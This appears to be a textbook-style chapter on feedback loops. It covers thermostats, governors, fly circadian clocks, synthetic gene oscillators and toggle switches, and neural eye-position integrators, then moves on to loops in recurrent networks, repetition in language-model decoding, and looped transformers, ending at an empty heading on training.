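*Feedback* is the influence of a component's output on its own later activity. Negative feedback opposes the change that started it, while positive feedback adds to that change. As with any path, the sign of a feedback loop is the product of the signs of its arrows, so a loop is negative if it has an odd number of suppressing arrows and positive if it has an even number.

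A heater and its thermostat form a negative loop, because the heater warms the room and the warmth switches the heater off. Two shops that match each other's prices form a positive loop. Two components that suppress each other also form a positive loop, because a rise in A lowers B, which then suppresses A less, so A rises further.

The sign of an arrow can depend on how active a component already is. In a review of cellular rhythms, Goldbeter (2002) mentions a receptor that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. Calcium activates this receptor at some concentrations and inhibits it at others, so the loop has no single sign.

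A material cycle may involve no feedback. A steady river, for example, returns water to the sea without regulating anything. Anatomists use "feedback" more loosely, for any connection from a higher brain area to a lower one, but such a connection is part of a loop only if the neurons that receive it also influence the neurons that send it. In everyday speech, feedback is information about how well someone did, such as a teacher's mark on an essay. It forms a loop only if the pupil then writes differently and the next mark changes. A mark that leads the pupil to correct mistakes is negative feedback in the technical sense, even if it is given kindly.

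### How negative feedback steadies an output

Suppose that a component multiplies its input by *A*, and that a share *B* of its output returns and counts against the input. If *x* comes in from outside and *y* is the output, then

*y* = *A*(*x* − *By*)

Collecting the terms in *y* gives *y*(1 + *AB*) = *Ax*, and so

*y*/*x* = *A*/(1 + *AB*)

Engineers call this ratio the *closed-loop gain*. With *A* = 100 and *B* = 0.1, it is 100/11 ≈ 9.1. If the component wears out and *A* falls to 50, the gain is 50/6 ≈ 8.3, so the output drops by only about 8 per cent. Without the loop, it would halve. The loop also reduces any disturbance added to the output by a factor of 1 + *AB*, which is 11 when *A* = 100.

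Closing the loop steadies the gain but also reduces it well below its original value of 100. The loop also doesn't protect against faults in the part that measures the output. A thermostat, for example, can make up for a weak heater but not for an inaccurate thermometer. If the measuring part reads 10 per cent too high, *B* is 0.11 and the gain falls to 100/12 ≈ 8.3, the same loss as from halving *A*.

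A loop of this kind reduces an error without removing it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), drew a distinction on this basis between two kinds of device for keeping a machine at constant speed. A *moderator* adds resistance in proportion to the excess speed. If *V* is the intended speed, *P* the driving power, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the moderator, the machine ends up at

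speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

A stronger moderator leaves a smaller error, but some error always remains, because without it the moderator would do nothing. A *governor* keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the machine runs too fast, and keeps reducing it for as long as the machine runs too slow. It can stop adjusting only when the speed is exactly *V*. By this standard, the well-known governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engine is a moderator.

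Physiologists use the same idea to explain *homeostasis*, Walter Cannon's name from the 1920s for the way a body stays much the same inside while its surroundings change. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, warn against describing this as an equilibrium with the environment, since a body in thermodynamic equilibrium with its environment is dead. A person at 37°C in a cool room constantly loses heat and has to keep producing more. The temperature the body maintains also rises and falls by about one degree each day.

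### One pattern, four behaviours

The closed-loop gain tells us where a system would settle, but not whether it settles. Suppose that a system corrects itself in steps, and that each correction is *k* times the present deviation. Every step then multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k*. Starting from a deviation of 8:

| *k* | Successive deviations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Settles smoothly |
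| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Settles while alternating |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Alternates for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Alternates and grows |

The graph and its sign are the same in every row, and only the strength of the correction, *k*, differs. Increasing *k* helps only up to *k* = 1, which removes the deviation in a single step.

Maxwell found that real governors behave in this way. A more powerful governor generally brings its machine back to speed faster, but beyond some point a disturbance turns into a growing oscillation. When the engineer Fleeming Jenkin turned up the strength of his adjustable governor far enough, it began to oscillate and the main shaft jerked. The remedy was to resist the governor's motion, for example by connecting it to a weight hung in a thick liquid.

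Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow ran into the same problem when they tried to steer anti-aircraft guns by feedback from the target. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, recounts that a noisy signal and a quick response sent their system into uncontrollable oscillations. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth told them of similar behaviour in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The three then argued that negative feedback gives a system a goal, namely the state it maintains.

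Delay makes a loop less stable. Anyone who has adjusted a shower with a long pipe knows the result: the water is too cold, we turn the tap, nothing happens, we turn it further, and then it scalds us. Suppose that each correction depends on the deviation one step earlier:

next deviation = present deviation − *k* × previous deviation

With *k* = 1 and a deviation of 8 at the first two steps, the sequence is 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and so on. The strength that was ideal with up-to-date information now produces a permanent oscillation, and any greater strength makes the swings grow.

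### The daily clock

The endless alternation in the table is a poor model of a biological rhythm because it requires *k* to be exactly 2, and the size of the swings always depends on the first deviation. A more durable rhythm needs *nonlinearity*, meaning an effect that is not proportional to its cause. Suppose *k* is 2.5, which makes the swings grow, but no single correction can exceed 10, just as a furnace has a maximum output. A deviation of 1 then grows until the system alternates between about 5.1 and −4.9. A deviation of 12 shrinks at first and ends up alternating between 4.5 and −5.5. In both cases, each swing ends up covering 10 units. Because small swings grow and large ones shrink, the rhythm survives disturbances. In systems that change smoothly, a repeating path that draws in nearby states like this is called a *limit cycle*.

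The clock that tells a fruit fly the time of day seems to work on this principle. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer described mutant flies whose daily rhythm was too short, too long or missing, and traced all three defects to one gene, *period*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, both rise and fall daily, the protein about eight hours behind the RNA. They proposed that PER suppresses its own gene:

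gene → RNA → PER → PER in the nucleus ⊣ gene

We can follow this loop in our heads and see why PER would rise and then fall, but not whether the swings would last or die away. Albert Goldbeter answered this with a model in 1995, *A Model for Circadian Oscillations in the Drosophila Period Protein (PER)*. It has five equations: one for the RNA, three for forms of PER with different numbers of phosphate groups attached, and one for PER in the nucleus. The equation for the amount of RNA, *M*, is

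rate of change of *M* = *v*ₛ*K*ⁿ/(*K*ⁿ + *P*ⁿ) − *v*ₘ*M*/(*K*ₘ + *M*)

The first term is production, which falls to half its maximum *v*ₛ when PER in the nucleus, *P*, reaches the level *K*. The exponent *n* sets how steeply production falls as *P* rises. If *P* doubles from *K* to 2*K*, production falls from a half to a third of the maximum when *n* is 1, but to a seventeenth when *n* is 4. The second term is breakdown, which cannot go faster than *v*ₘ however much RNA there is.

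The model settles to a steady state for some values of the constants, but approaches a limit cycle with a period of 24 hours for others that Goldbeter considered biologically plausible. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that changing only the maximum rate at which PER breaks down gave periods from 19.3 to 64 hours, and that the rhythm disappeared outside a certain range of rates. This suggested how mutations in one gene could shorten or lengthen the rhythm's period.

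The phosphate groups matter because attaching them takes time. To see why that helps, compare an older and simpler model by Brian Goodwin, in which a gene suppresses itself through three steps. According to *The Goodwin Model*, it oscillates only if *n* is above 8, which many biologists consider unrealistic. We can derive the 8 for three steps with equal rates of decay:

1. When the production of a substance swings up and down, the amount of the substance also swings, but later and by a smaller proportion. If it lags by *θ* degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle, the swing shrinks to cos *θ* of its size.
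2. To keep a rhythm going, a peak must return as a peak. The suppression turns peaks into troughs, which accounts for 180 degrees, so the three steps must supply the other 180, or 60 each.
3. Since cos 60° = ½, the three steps together shrink the swing to ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.
4. The suppression must make up for this by enlarging the swing eightfold, and an exponent of *n* can enlarge a small proportional swing by less than *n* times.

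With five equal steps, each needs to lag by only 36 degrees, and the required enlargement falls to about 2.9, so more delay allows weaker suppression. In Goldbeter's model, the limit on the speed of breakdown is a further nonlinearity that also helps.

The model was wrong about an important step, how PER suppresses its own gene. PER can't attach to DNA, so it acts indirectly, by disabling other proteins that activate the gene. The correction replaces one suppressing arrow with a suppressing arrow followed by an activating one, so the loop is still negative. Later models added more components, with ten equations for the fly and sixteen for mammals. A loop within each cell also doesn't explain why a whole animal's rhythm is regular. When researchers separated neurons in the clock region of the mammalian brain from one another, the neurons' periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. With their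 connections intact, the neurons kept a much more regular common rhythm.

### A ring of three genes

In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a clock out of genes that belong to no natural one. They put three genes into *E. coli* so that each one's protein suppresses the next gene in the ring:

LacI ⊣ TetR ⊣ CI ⊣ LacI

Three suppressing arrows make a negative loop. A rise in LacI lowers TetR, which lets CI rise, which brings LacI down again.

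Their equations showed that such a ring could either oscillate or settle to a steady state, so they chose parts that favoured oscillation. They used strong genes that the proteins could shut off almost completely. They also tagged each protein so that the cell would destroy it faster, because proteins normally last much longer than messenger RNA and the model oscillated more readily when the two lifetimes were similar.

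A fluorescent protein, which TetR also suppressed, made the rhythm visible under a microscope. In each of three films, at least 40 per cent of the cells oscillated, with a mean period of 160 minutes and a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so daughter cells must have inherited the state of the clock. The clock was noisy, however, and sister cells soon fell out of sync. Elowitz and Leibler disrupted the rhythm by adding a chemical that interferes with LacI, which is good evidence that the ring produced the rhythm. But the cells that failed to oscillate contained the same ring, so the wiring alone did not guarantee a rhythm.

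### Runaway and switching

In a positive loop, a change comes back with the same sign. If each trip round the loop returns *w* times the change, an initial change of 1 grows to

1 + *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = 1/(1 − *w*)

as long as *w* is below 1. The loop doubles the change if *w* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *w* is 0.9. If *w* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the change runs away, like the howl of a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker.

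Bechtel gives an example from yeast. Glycolysis uses some ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in its first steps and makes more ATP later. The added ATP speeds up the first steps, which leads to still more ATP. Normally a negative feedback loop restrains the first steps. In a mutant without that restraint, the products of the early steps build up and the yeast fails to grow even with plenty of glucose.

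Runaway has to stop somewhere, and where it stops may be a second stable state. Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, used this to build a switch from two genes whose proteins suppress each other. If *u* and *v* are the amounts of the two proteins, a simple version of their model is

rate of change of *u* = 2.5/(1 + *v*²) − *u*

rate of change of *v* = 2.5/(1 + *u*²) − *v*

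Both rates are zero when *u* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, because 2.5/1.25 = 2 and 2.5/5 = 0.5. By symmetry, they are also zero when *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 2. These two states are stable. The rates are also zero in a third state, with both proteins at about 1.1, but any small difference between the two levels then grows until the system reaches one of the stable states.

The switch depends on more than the sign of the loop. If we replace the squares with plain *u* and *v*, only one steady state remains, with equal amounts of both proteins. If we keep the squares but lower the second gene's production rate from 2.5 to 1, the first protein always ends up more abundant. Gardner and colleagues concluded that at least one of the suppressions must be steeper than plain *u* or *v* would make it, and that the two production rates must be roughly balanced.

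They built six versions of the switch and turned each one on with a chemical for six hours. Five stayed on after they washed the chemical out, and these also stayed off once switched off. In a longer test, one version held either state for 22 hours. The sixth had the same wiring but fell back to its original state, probably because one of its proteins was a weaker suppressor and the two sides were out of balance. Speed also depended on the parts. One version took up to six hours to switch on, because the cells had to dilute the old protein as they grew, but heat switched it off within 35 minutes by destroying the other protein.

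The toggle switch and the ring of three genes used some of the same proteins in the same species. In the toggle switch, two genes suppress each other, which creates a positive feedback loop and makes the circuit act as a switch. In the ring, each of the three genes suppresses the next, which creates a negative feedback loop and makes the circuit oscillate like a clock.

Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other can also form a switch, with one group active and the other silent until some input reverses them. Goldbeter (2017), in *Dissipative structures and biological rhythms*, mentions a proposal that two such groups produce the transitions between dreaming sleep and other sleep, though the evidence he cites for it comes from models. He finds the same pattern in ecology, where either of two species competing for a resource may eliminate the other, depending on their initial numbers.

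### Holding the eyes still

A switch stores one of two states, but the brain must hold the eyes at any angle. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that precisely tuned positive feedback gives the neurons responsible a continuous line of steady states, one for each eye position. A brief command moves the neurons' activity along this line, and the activity stays at its new position when the command ends. Because that position is the running total of all the commands, neuroscientists call the circuit an *integrator*.

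*The autapse* reduces the idea to one neuron that excites itself. Suppose that its activity *x* would fade with a decay time of 0.1 seconds if left alone, which means that it would fall to about 37 per cent in that time. The loop returns *w* times the activity, so

rate of change of *x* = (−*x* + *wx*)/0.1 = −*x*(1 − *w*)/0.1

The decay time is therefore 0.1/(1 − *w*) seconds:

| *w* | What happens to the activity |
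|---|---|
| 0 | Fades with a decay time of 0.1 s |
| 0.9 | Fades with a decay time of 1 s |
| 0.99 | Fades with a decay time of 10 s |
| 0.995 | Fades with a decay time of 20 s |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.005 | Grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 s |

Weakening the loop by half a per cent, from 0.995 to 0.99, halves how long the memory lasts, and strengthening it by one per cent makes the eyes run off to the side. Living synapses seem unlikely to be this precise by themselves. This is the *fine-tuning problem*, and researchers have proposed several solutions.

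One proposal is that the brain keeps adjusting the loop. If *w* is too low, the eyes slide back towards the centre and the image slips across the retina. If it is too high, the image slips the other way. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback* hypothesises that the brain uses this slip as an error signal to tune the circuit. Experimenters tested this by moving the surroundings of goldfish to imitate the slip. After many hours, the fish's eyes drifted even in the dark, inwards or outwards depending on the training. A slow negative loop through the eyes and the visible world would then keep a fast positive loop close to *w* = 1. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* also treats precise tuning as necessary, and models how the cerebellum could learn it first and then pass it on to the integrator.

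Another solution is to build the integrator from units that are each stably on or off. A slight error in the loop is too weak to switch a unit, so the total activity doesn't drift. But the eyes can then hold only a limited number of positions, and the circuit doesn't respond to commands too weak to switch a unit.

*Balanced cortical microcircuitry for maintaining information in working memory* proposes a loop that opposes change. Excitation and inhibition cancel when activity is steady, but excitation responds more slowly. When activity starts to fall, inhibition falls first, and the excess of excitation props the activity up. If the strength of this correction is *D*, the equation becomes

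(0.1 + *D*) × rate of change of *x* = −*x*

and the decay time is 0.1 + *D* seconds. With *D* = 19.9 it is 20 seconds, and weakening *D* by half a per cent reduces it by only a tenth of a second. The circuit still needs excitation and inhibition to balance, but damage that weakens both equally leaves the balance intact.

Persistent activity may not need a positive loop. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* shows that a chain of stages can also maintain activity by passing it along. If each stage holds the activity for 0.1 seconds, 200 stages can hold it for about 20 seconds, and a neuron that receives input from all of them can fire steadily throughout. So when neurons keep firing after a brief input, we can't conclude that there is a loop without examining their connections.

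It is also difficult to identify which loop is responsible for a behaviour. The neurons that hold the eyes in position lie on both sides of the brain, and the two sides inhibit each other. This makes a positive loop, and a leading hypothesis was that the loop stored the eye position. *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator* tested this in goldfish by silencing one side with drugs. If mutual inhibition had been responsible, the eyes should have drifted over their whole range, but they drifted over only half of it. The study concludes that mutual inhibition coordinates the two sides and does not supply the positive feedback. In its model, a synapse has no effect until activity passes a threshold. If only one side is above the threshold at a time, influence can't travel all the way round the loop, even though a wiring diagram shows a closed path.

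That leaves excitation within each side as the natural candidate, but Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, show that many models with different proportions of excitation and inhibition have a line of steady states. They used light to disturb the neurons directly because models with the same undisturbed activity can differ in how they recover.

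### Thomas's two rules

The biologist René Thomas proposed two rules that connect the sign of a loop with what a system can do:

- a system can have several stable states only if it contains a positive loop;
- a system can sustain an oscillation only if it contains a negative loop.

Both rules state conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. The sixth toggle switch had a positive loop but only one stable state, and Goldbeter's clock settles to a steady level for some values of its constants. The rules are therefore most useful for ruling out mechanisms. If a cell has two stable states under the same conditions, its mechanism must contain a positive loop, though that loop may not appear in any existing diagram.

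Mathematicians have proved versions of both rules, although Goldbeter's 2017 review calls the first a conjecture. The proofs apply to systems that change smoothly under fixed laws, with no external rhythm driving them. The simplest versions also require each arrow to keep the same sign at all levels of activity. In the second rule, the negative loop must contain at least two components, and "sustain" means the system returns to the oscillation after a small disturbance.

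These conditions matter. Suppose one shop charges £10 and another £12, and every morning each adopts the other's price from the day before. The prices swap every day for ever, although the loop is positive. The second rule doesn't apply here, because the prices jump. If each shop instead moves its price gradually towards the other's at the same rate, both prices settle at £11.

Another apparent exception comes from rhythms that biologists attribute to positive feedback. In one model of glycolysis, the product of a reaction speeds up the enzyme that makes it, and the result is a series of sharp pulses. But the reaction also uses up its raw material:

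raw material → product ⊣ raw material

This second loop is negative. The positive loop makes each pulse rise steeply, and the negative loop ends it by exhausting the supply, which must recover before the next pulse can begin.

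## Loops in trained networks

Engineers lay out a neural network's possible connections, and so decide whether it can contain a closed path. Training then sets how strongly influence travels round that path, if at all. A loop can also run outside the network, through the text it produces or the program that trains it.

| System | Closed path | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | From neurons back to neurons | The architecture |
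| Standard transformer, one forward pass | None | – |
| Language model writing a text | From each output token to the next input | The program that runs the model |
| Looped transformer | From the last repeated layer to the first | The architecture |
| Any network during training | From the error back to the weights | The training program |

### Recurrent networks

In a *recurrent* network, the neurons' activity at one moment is part of their input at the next. A common version gives each neuron a value *x* that changes according to

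rate of change of *x*ᵢ = −*x*ᵢ + *J*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *J*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + … + *J*ᵢₙ*r*ₙ + input

Here *r*ₖ is the firing rate of neuron *k*, and *J*ᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron *i*. A network of 1,000 neurons all connected to one another has nearly 500,000 loops of two neurons and far more of three. We would learn little about the whole network by working out the sign of each loop.

Researchers have looked for other descriptions since the early 1990s, when, as Barez and colleagues recount, some rewrote small recurrent networks as machines with a finite list of states. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search instead for *fixed points*, which are states that the network would never leave if nothing disturbed it. If *F*(*x*) lists the rates of change of all the neurons in state *x*, they define

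*q*(*x*) = ½|*F*(*x*)|²

The quantity *q* is half the squared speed of the network. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so a standard minimisation program can start from some state and move to states with lower and lower *q*. Each search ends at a single point, so the search is repeated from many states that the network passes through while it works. Running the network until it settles would miss every fixed point that the network tends to move away from.

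They then work out what a small push does near each fixed point. At an *attractor*, pushes in every direction fade. At a *saddle*, pushes fade in most directions but grow in one or a few. Their simplest example has two variables:

rate of change of *x*₁ = (1 − *x*₁²)*x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = *x*₁/2 − *x*₂

Both rates are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The first two points are attractors and the third is a saddle, from which a slight push sends the system to one attractor or the other. The two-gene toggle switch has the same arrangement, with its unstable middle state as the saddle.

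Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 neurons trained to store three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three input lines, and each of three outputs has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own line. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To see whether the network used the saddles, they varied the strength of a pulse that normally flips one bit. Stronger pulses brought the network's state closer to a saddle, until it finally crossed over to the other memory.

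Most of this network's connections were random and fixed. Training changed only the output weights, but because the outputs fed back into the network, this also changed the loop. The trained network had eight attractors with saddles between them, a structure nobody had specified. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, and the extra saddles serve no obvious purpose.

A trained loop can work without being exact. Another of their networks had to output the average of the last two pulses, which required storing two numbers. An ideal solution would be a plane of fixed points, much like the line of steady states proposed for eye position. The trained network had a plane of very slow points instead. Its activity drifted along this plane over 1,000 seconds, but a typical trial took about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

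Fixed points describe what a loop does without showing which component influences which. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) makes this point with two small networks that behave identically but have different connections. A similar example is

next *x* = 0.5*x* + *cy*

next *y* = 0.5*y*

If *x* starts at 8 and *y* at 0, *x* takes the values 8, 4, 2, 1 whatever *c* is. The fixed point and the eigenvalues don't depend on *c* either. But setting *y* to 1 changes the later values of *x* when *c* is 1 and not when *c* is 0. We therefore still need an intervention to tell whether to draw an arrow from *y* to *x*.

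### Dynamical motifs

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used fixed points to study how one recurrent network performs 15 tasks. In each trial, one input specifies the task and others represent a direction on a circle. In the MemoryPro task, the network must store the direction after the stimulus disappears and then respond in that direction, while in MemoryAnti it must respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks require an immediate response or a comparison of two stimuli.

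A *dynamical motif* is a set of fixed points, with the activity around them, that does a particular job. It is a pattern of activity, unlike a wiring motif, and several can exist in the same set of connections. To remember a direction, for example, the network used an approximate ring of fixed points, each standing for one direction. At the signal to respond, the ring turned so that it began to affect the output.

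Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same motif by gradually changing the input from one task's instruction to the other's and locating the fixed points at each step. In a network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring moved smoothly from one task to the other, so they counted it as shared. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth change, because a different path between the two instructions might have avoided it.

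They also sorted the neurons into clusters by the task stages in which their activity varied most, and silenced one cluster at a time. Silencing one of these clusters impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points for the stimulus stage hardly moved, but the ring no longer turned towards the output when it was time to respond. This explains the pattern of errors better than a list of impaired tasks would, because it identifies the step that failed.

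In the most interesting test, the team trained a network on the other 14 tasks, then froze all the connections between neurons and trained it on MemoryAnti by adjusting only the 256 weights through which the new instruction reached the neurons. The network learned the task. Training on just two earlier tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory period, prepared it about as well as training on all 14. The network learned much more slowly, or failed to learn, when its earlier training included no opposite responses or when it had no earlier training.

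Success alone doesn't prove reuse, because some networks without the "opposite" motif eventually acquired it through the new input weights. Their connections had not changed, so an input can create a new motif in an existing loop. The evidence for reuse is therefore the faster learning combined with the matching fixed points. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) again found a ring-like memory in a network trained on the same family of tasks, but agrees that each task must be analysed separately to establish reuse.

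Training produced this organisation, since untrained networks with the same architecture and inputs lacked the trained networks' pattern of similarities between tasks. Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs between tasks, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing.

### What "feedback" can mean in a transformer

A standard transformer has no closed path within a forward pass, because influence moves only to later layers, at the same token or later ones. Layer 20's output at the fifth token can affect layer 21 at that token and, through attention, at the sixth, but it can't affect layer 10 at either token.

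We can test whether a late layer gives feedback to an early one by overwriting the late layer's output. The early layer's activity on the same forward pass will stay exactly the same. Patrawala and colleagues observed a layer undoing part of what the previous layer wrote, but this is not feedback by this test. A diagram that merges a late attention head with an early one may show a cycle, but overwriting the late head's output would still have no effect on the early head.

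Attribution methods calculate backward from the output to the early layers, but they measure how much the early layers affect the output, so the causal arrows they support still point forward.

### The loop through the output

Language models write one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program chooses one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In a standard transformer, a late layer can influence an early one only through this loop. The loop carries little information, at most 16 bits per token with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers for every token.

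How the program chooses each token also matters. In *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable token. In *sampling*, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a *temperature* setting determines how often it chooses less probable tokens.

Greedy decoding often makes models repeat themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give an example of a model writing the same sentence about a lunar crater again and again. Such repetition is very rare in human writing, at about 0.02% in the Wikipedia articles they used. To find the cause, they opened the loop by repeating a sentence up to 100 times themselves, feeding the text to the model, and recording the probability it gave each token of the sentence in each repetition.

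After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable. Their probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the rise was faster for ordinary sentences, which had a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding picks probable words, so the model's own sentences are especially likely to start a loop.

This is positive feedback, because each repetition raises the chance of another. If the program samples, and each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence comes back 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This rises to 90% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.999. Small increases near a probability of 1 therefore make a loop much harder to leave. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) also reports a rapid climb to near certainty.

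Later experiments changed what a model feeds back to itself or how strongly. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tests two models that listen and speak at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. Both models said it more often when it had been inserted more times. A *diffusion* language model drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps, and some versions feed each draft into the next step. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that strengthening this connection makes the text more repetitive.

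Engineers usually counter repetition with a second, negative loop. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that verbatim loops are still a problem, especially in long chats and small models, and that the standard remedies lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared or forbid certain repeated phrases. These rules are part of the program that chooses the tokens and leave the network unchanged. Xu and colleagues instead changed the network, training it on repeated sentences so that each repetition would lower the probability of the next by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, a token's probability would go from 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.2. The model repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text no worse.

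### Repetition without reinforcement

A text can repeat itself without positive feedback. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows this with small transformers trained to find a path through a maze-like graph. The start is one step from a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the goal 70% of the time and returns to the start 30%.

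A model can easily learn to return to the start but has difficulty learning which branch to choose. If it can't tell the branches apart, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each one 14%. Greedy decoding then picks the return, at 30%. The model keeps going back and forth between the start and the junction because it faces much the same situation at each visit. The probability of returning stays roughly constant, and earlier returns do not make the next one more likely.

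When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only went back and forth, the probability instead climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. These rare examples were enough to create positive feedback.

In a second version of the task, all five branches were equally good choices at each visit. The trained model still tended to favour the same branch from one visit to the next, possibly because it had already written that branch down. But its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chose it. The model's earlier output can't fully explain that persistence, so some of it must come from steady errors in what the model had learned.

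Real models seem to combine both causes. Pipis and colleagues found that models' confidence grows as they repeat a passage, and that small models loop more than the larger models whose answers they were trained to imitate. With greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition maths problems, compared with 4% for its teacher. When the teacher continued one of the small model's texts from just before the final loop, it made progress, so the text alone didn't force the repetition.

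### Does self-correction count as negative feedback?

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often stop to check a step or try another approach. This is negative feedback if a mistake in the text causes the model to write something that cancels the mistake's effect, but not if the model merely appears to correct itself.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, gave models 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got stuck repeating statements on 45% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, larger commercial models from 2025, almost never did. In a closer study of how such loops begin, words like "But" and "Wait" were most frequent just before the repetition, when the sentences were making the same points in different words.

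Duan and colleagues conclude that the model's attention to these words causes it to loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping texts makes this plausible, but being stuck on a hard problem could also cause both the words and the loop. Either way, "Wait" shows only that the model has started to reconsider. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that reached a contradiction, restarted, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times. It responded to the error without reducing it.

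An intervention could settle the question. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 3 is 51, adds 9 and answers 60. We change the 51 to 61 and let the model continue. We then repeat the experiment, but if the model writes a sentence that revises the 61, we delete that sentence before letting the model continue.

| Answer after the change | Answer with corrections deleted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | The model does not correct the error |
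| 60 | 70 | A written correction cancels the error |
| 60 | 60 | The right answer reaches the output by another route |

Only the second row shows negative feedback through the text. In the third, the model may have recalculated the product within a forward pass, in which case neither the written number nor its correction mattered. We should also check how often the model revises the 51 when we haven't altered it. A model that revises its numbers whether or not they are wrong would introduce errors as well as remove them.

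### Layers that run more than once

A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer sends the residual stream through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that this extra computation, unlike written reasoning, does not lengthen the text. Each layer's output affects the input it receives on later rounds, and damaging a layer affects every round.

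In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It solved none of a set of school maths problems with one round of the loop and 35 to 42% with 32 rounds, depending on how strictly they marked the format. The looped architecture alone did not guarantee this improvement. In an earlier training run, the repeated layers had come to ignore the state from the previous round, so the model predicted text no better with 32 rounds than with one.

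In the successful model, the state for many tokens settled to a fixed point. For others it circled in an *orbit*, as with the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, or drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues found the same patterns when they started the state from different random values. Orbits may help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, but seeing an orbit does not show that the model uses it.

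In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models, including Huginn, and found that settling was the usual outcome and orbits were rare. Three of the models settled quickly, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In a model that has settled, each repeated layer has its own fixed point, so the state still changes from layer to layer but passes through the same sequence in every round.

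Most of the settled models receive the original input again on every round. A simple equation shows why this can help:

next state = *ρ* × state + input

Here *ρ* has the same role as *w* in a positive loop. With *ρ* = 0.25 the state settles at 1.33 times the input, but with *ρ* = 1 it never settles, growing from zero to 16 times the input after 16 rounds and 128 times after 128. Real models add a nonlinear part, so the equation is only a guide.

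Blayney and colleagues tested it by training small models that differed mainly in *ρ*. The models ran for at most 16 rounds during training. When they later ran for up to 128, the model with *ρ* = 0.25 worked much as before, while the state of the model with *ρ* = 1 kept growing and its predictions got worse. This is stronger evidence than comparing Ouro with the other three models, because those models differ in many ways.

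Ablating a loop after it has settled can hide its function. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once the state has reached a fixed point, skipping further rounds leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who removed only late rounds would conclude that the loop does nothing, even if the early rounds had produced the entire result. The study trained 64 small looped models, all of which were perfectly accurate on problems of familiar length. On longer problems their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, but measurements taken after the models had settled did not distinguish the accurate models from the inaccurate ones.

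It is also unclear what the rounds before settling accomplish. Blayney and colleagues found that each round often goes through stages like those of a whole ordinary transformer. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of research on looped models, the evidence is mixed on whether these models carry out a hidden version of step-by-step written reasoning.

### Training as a loop outside the network

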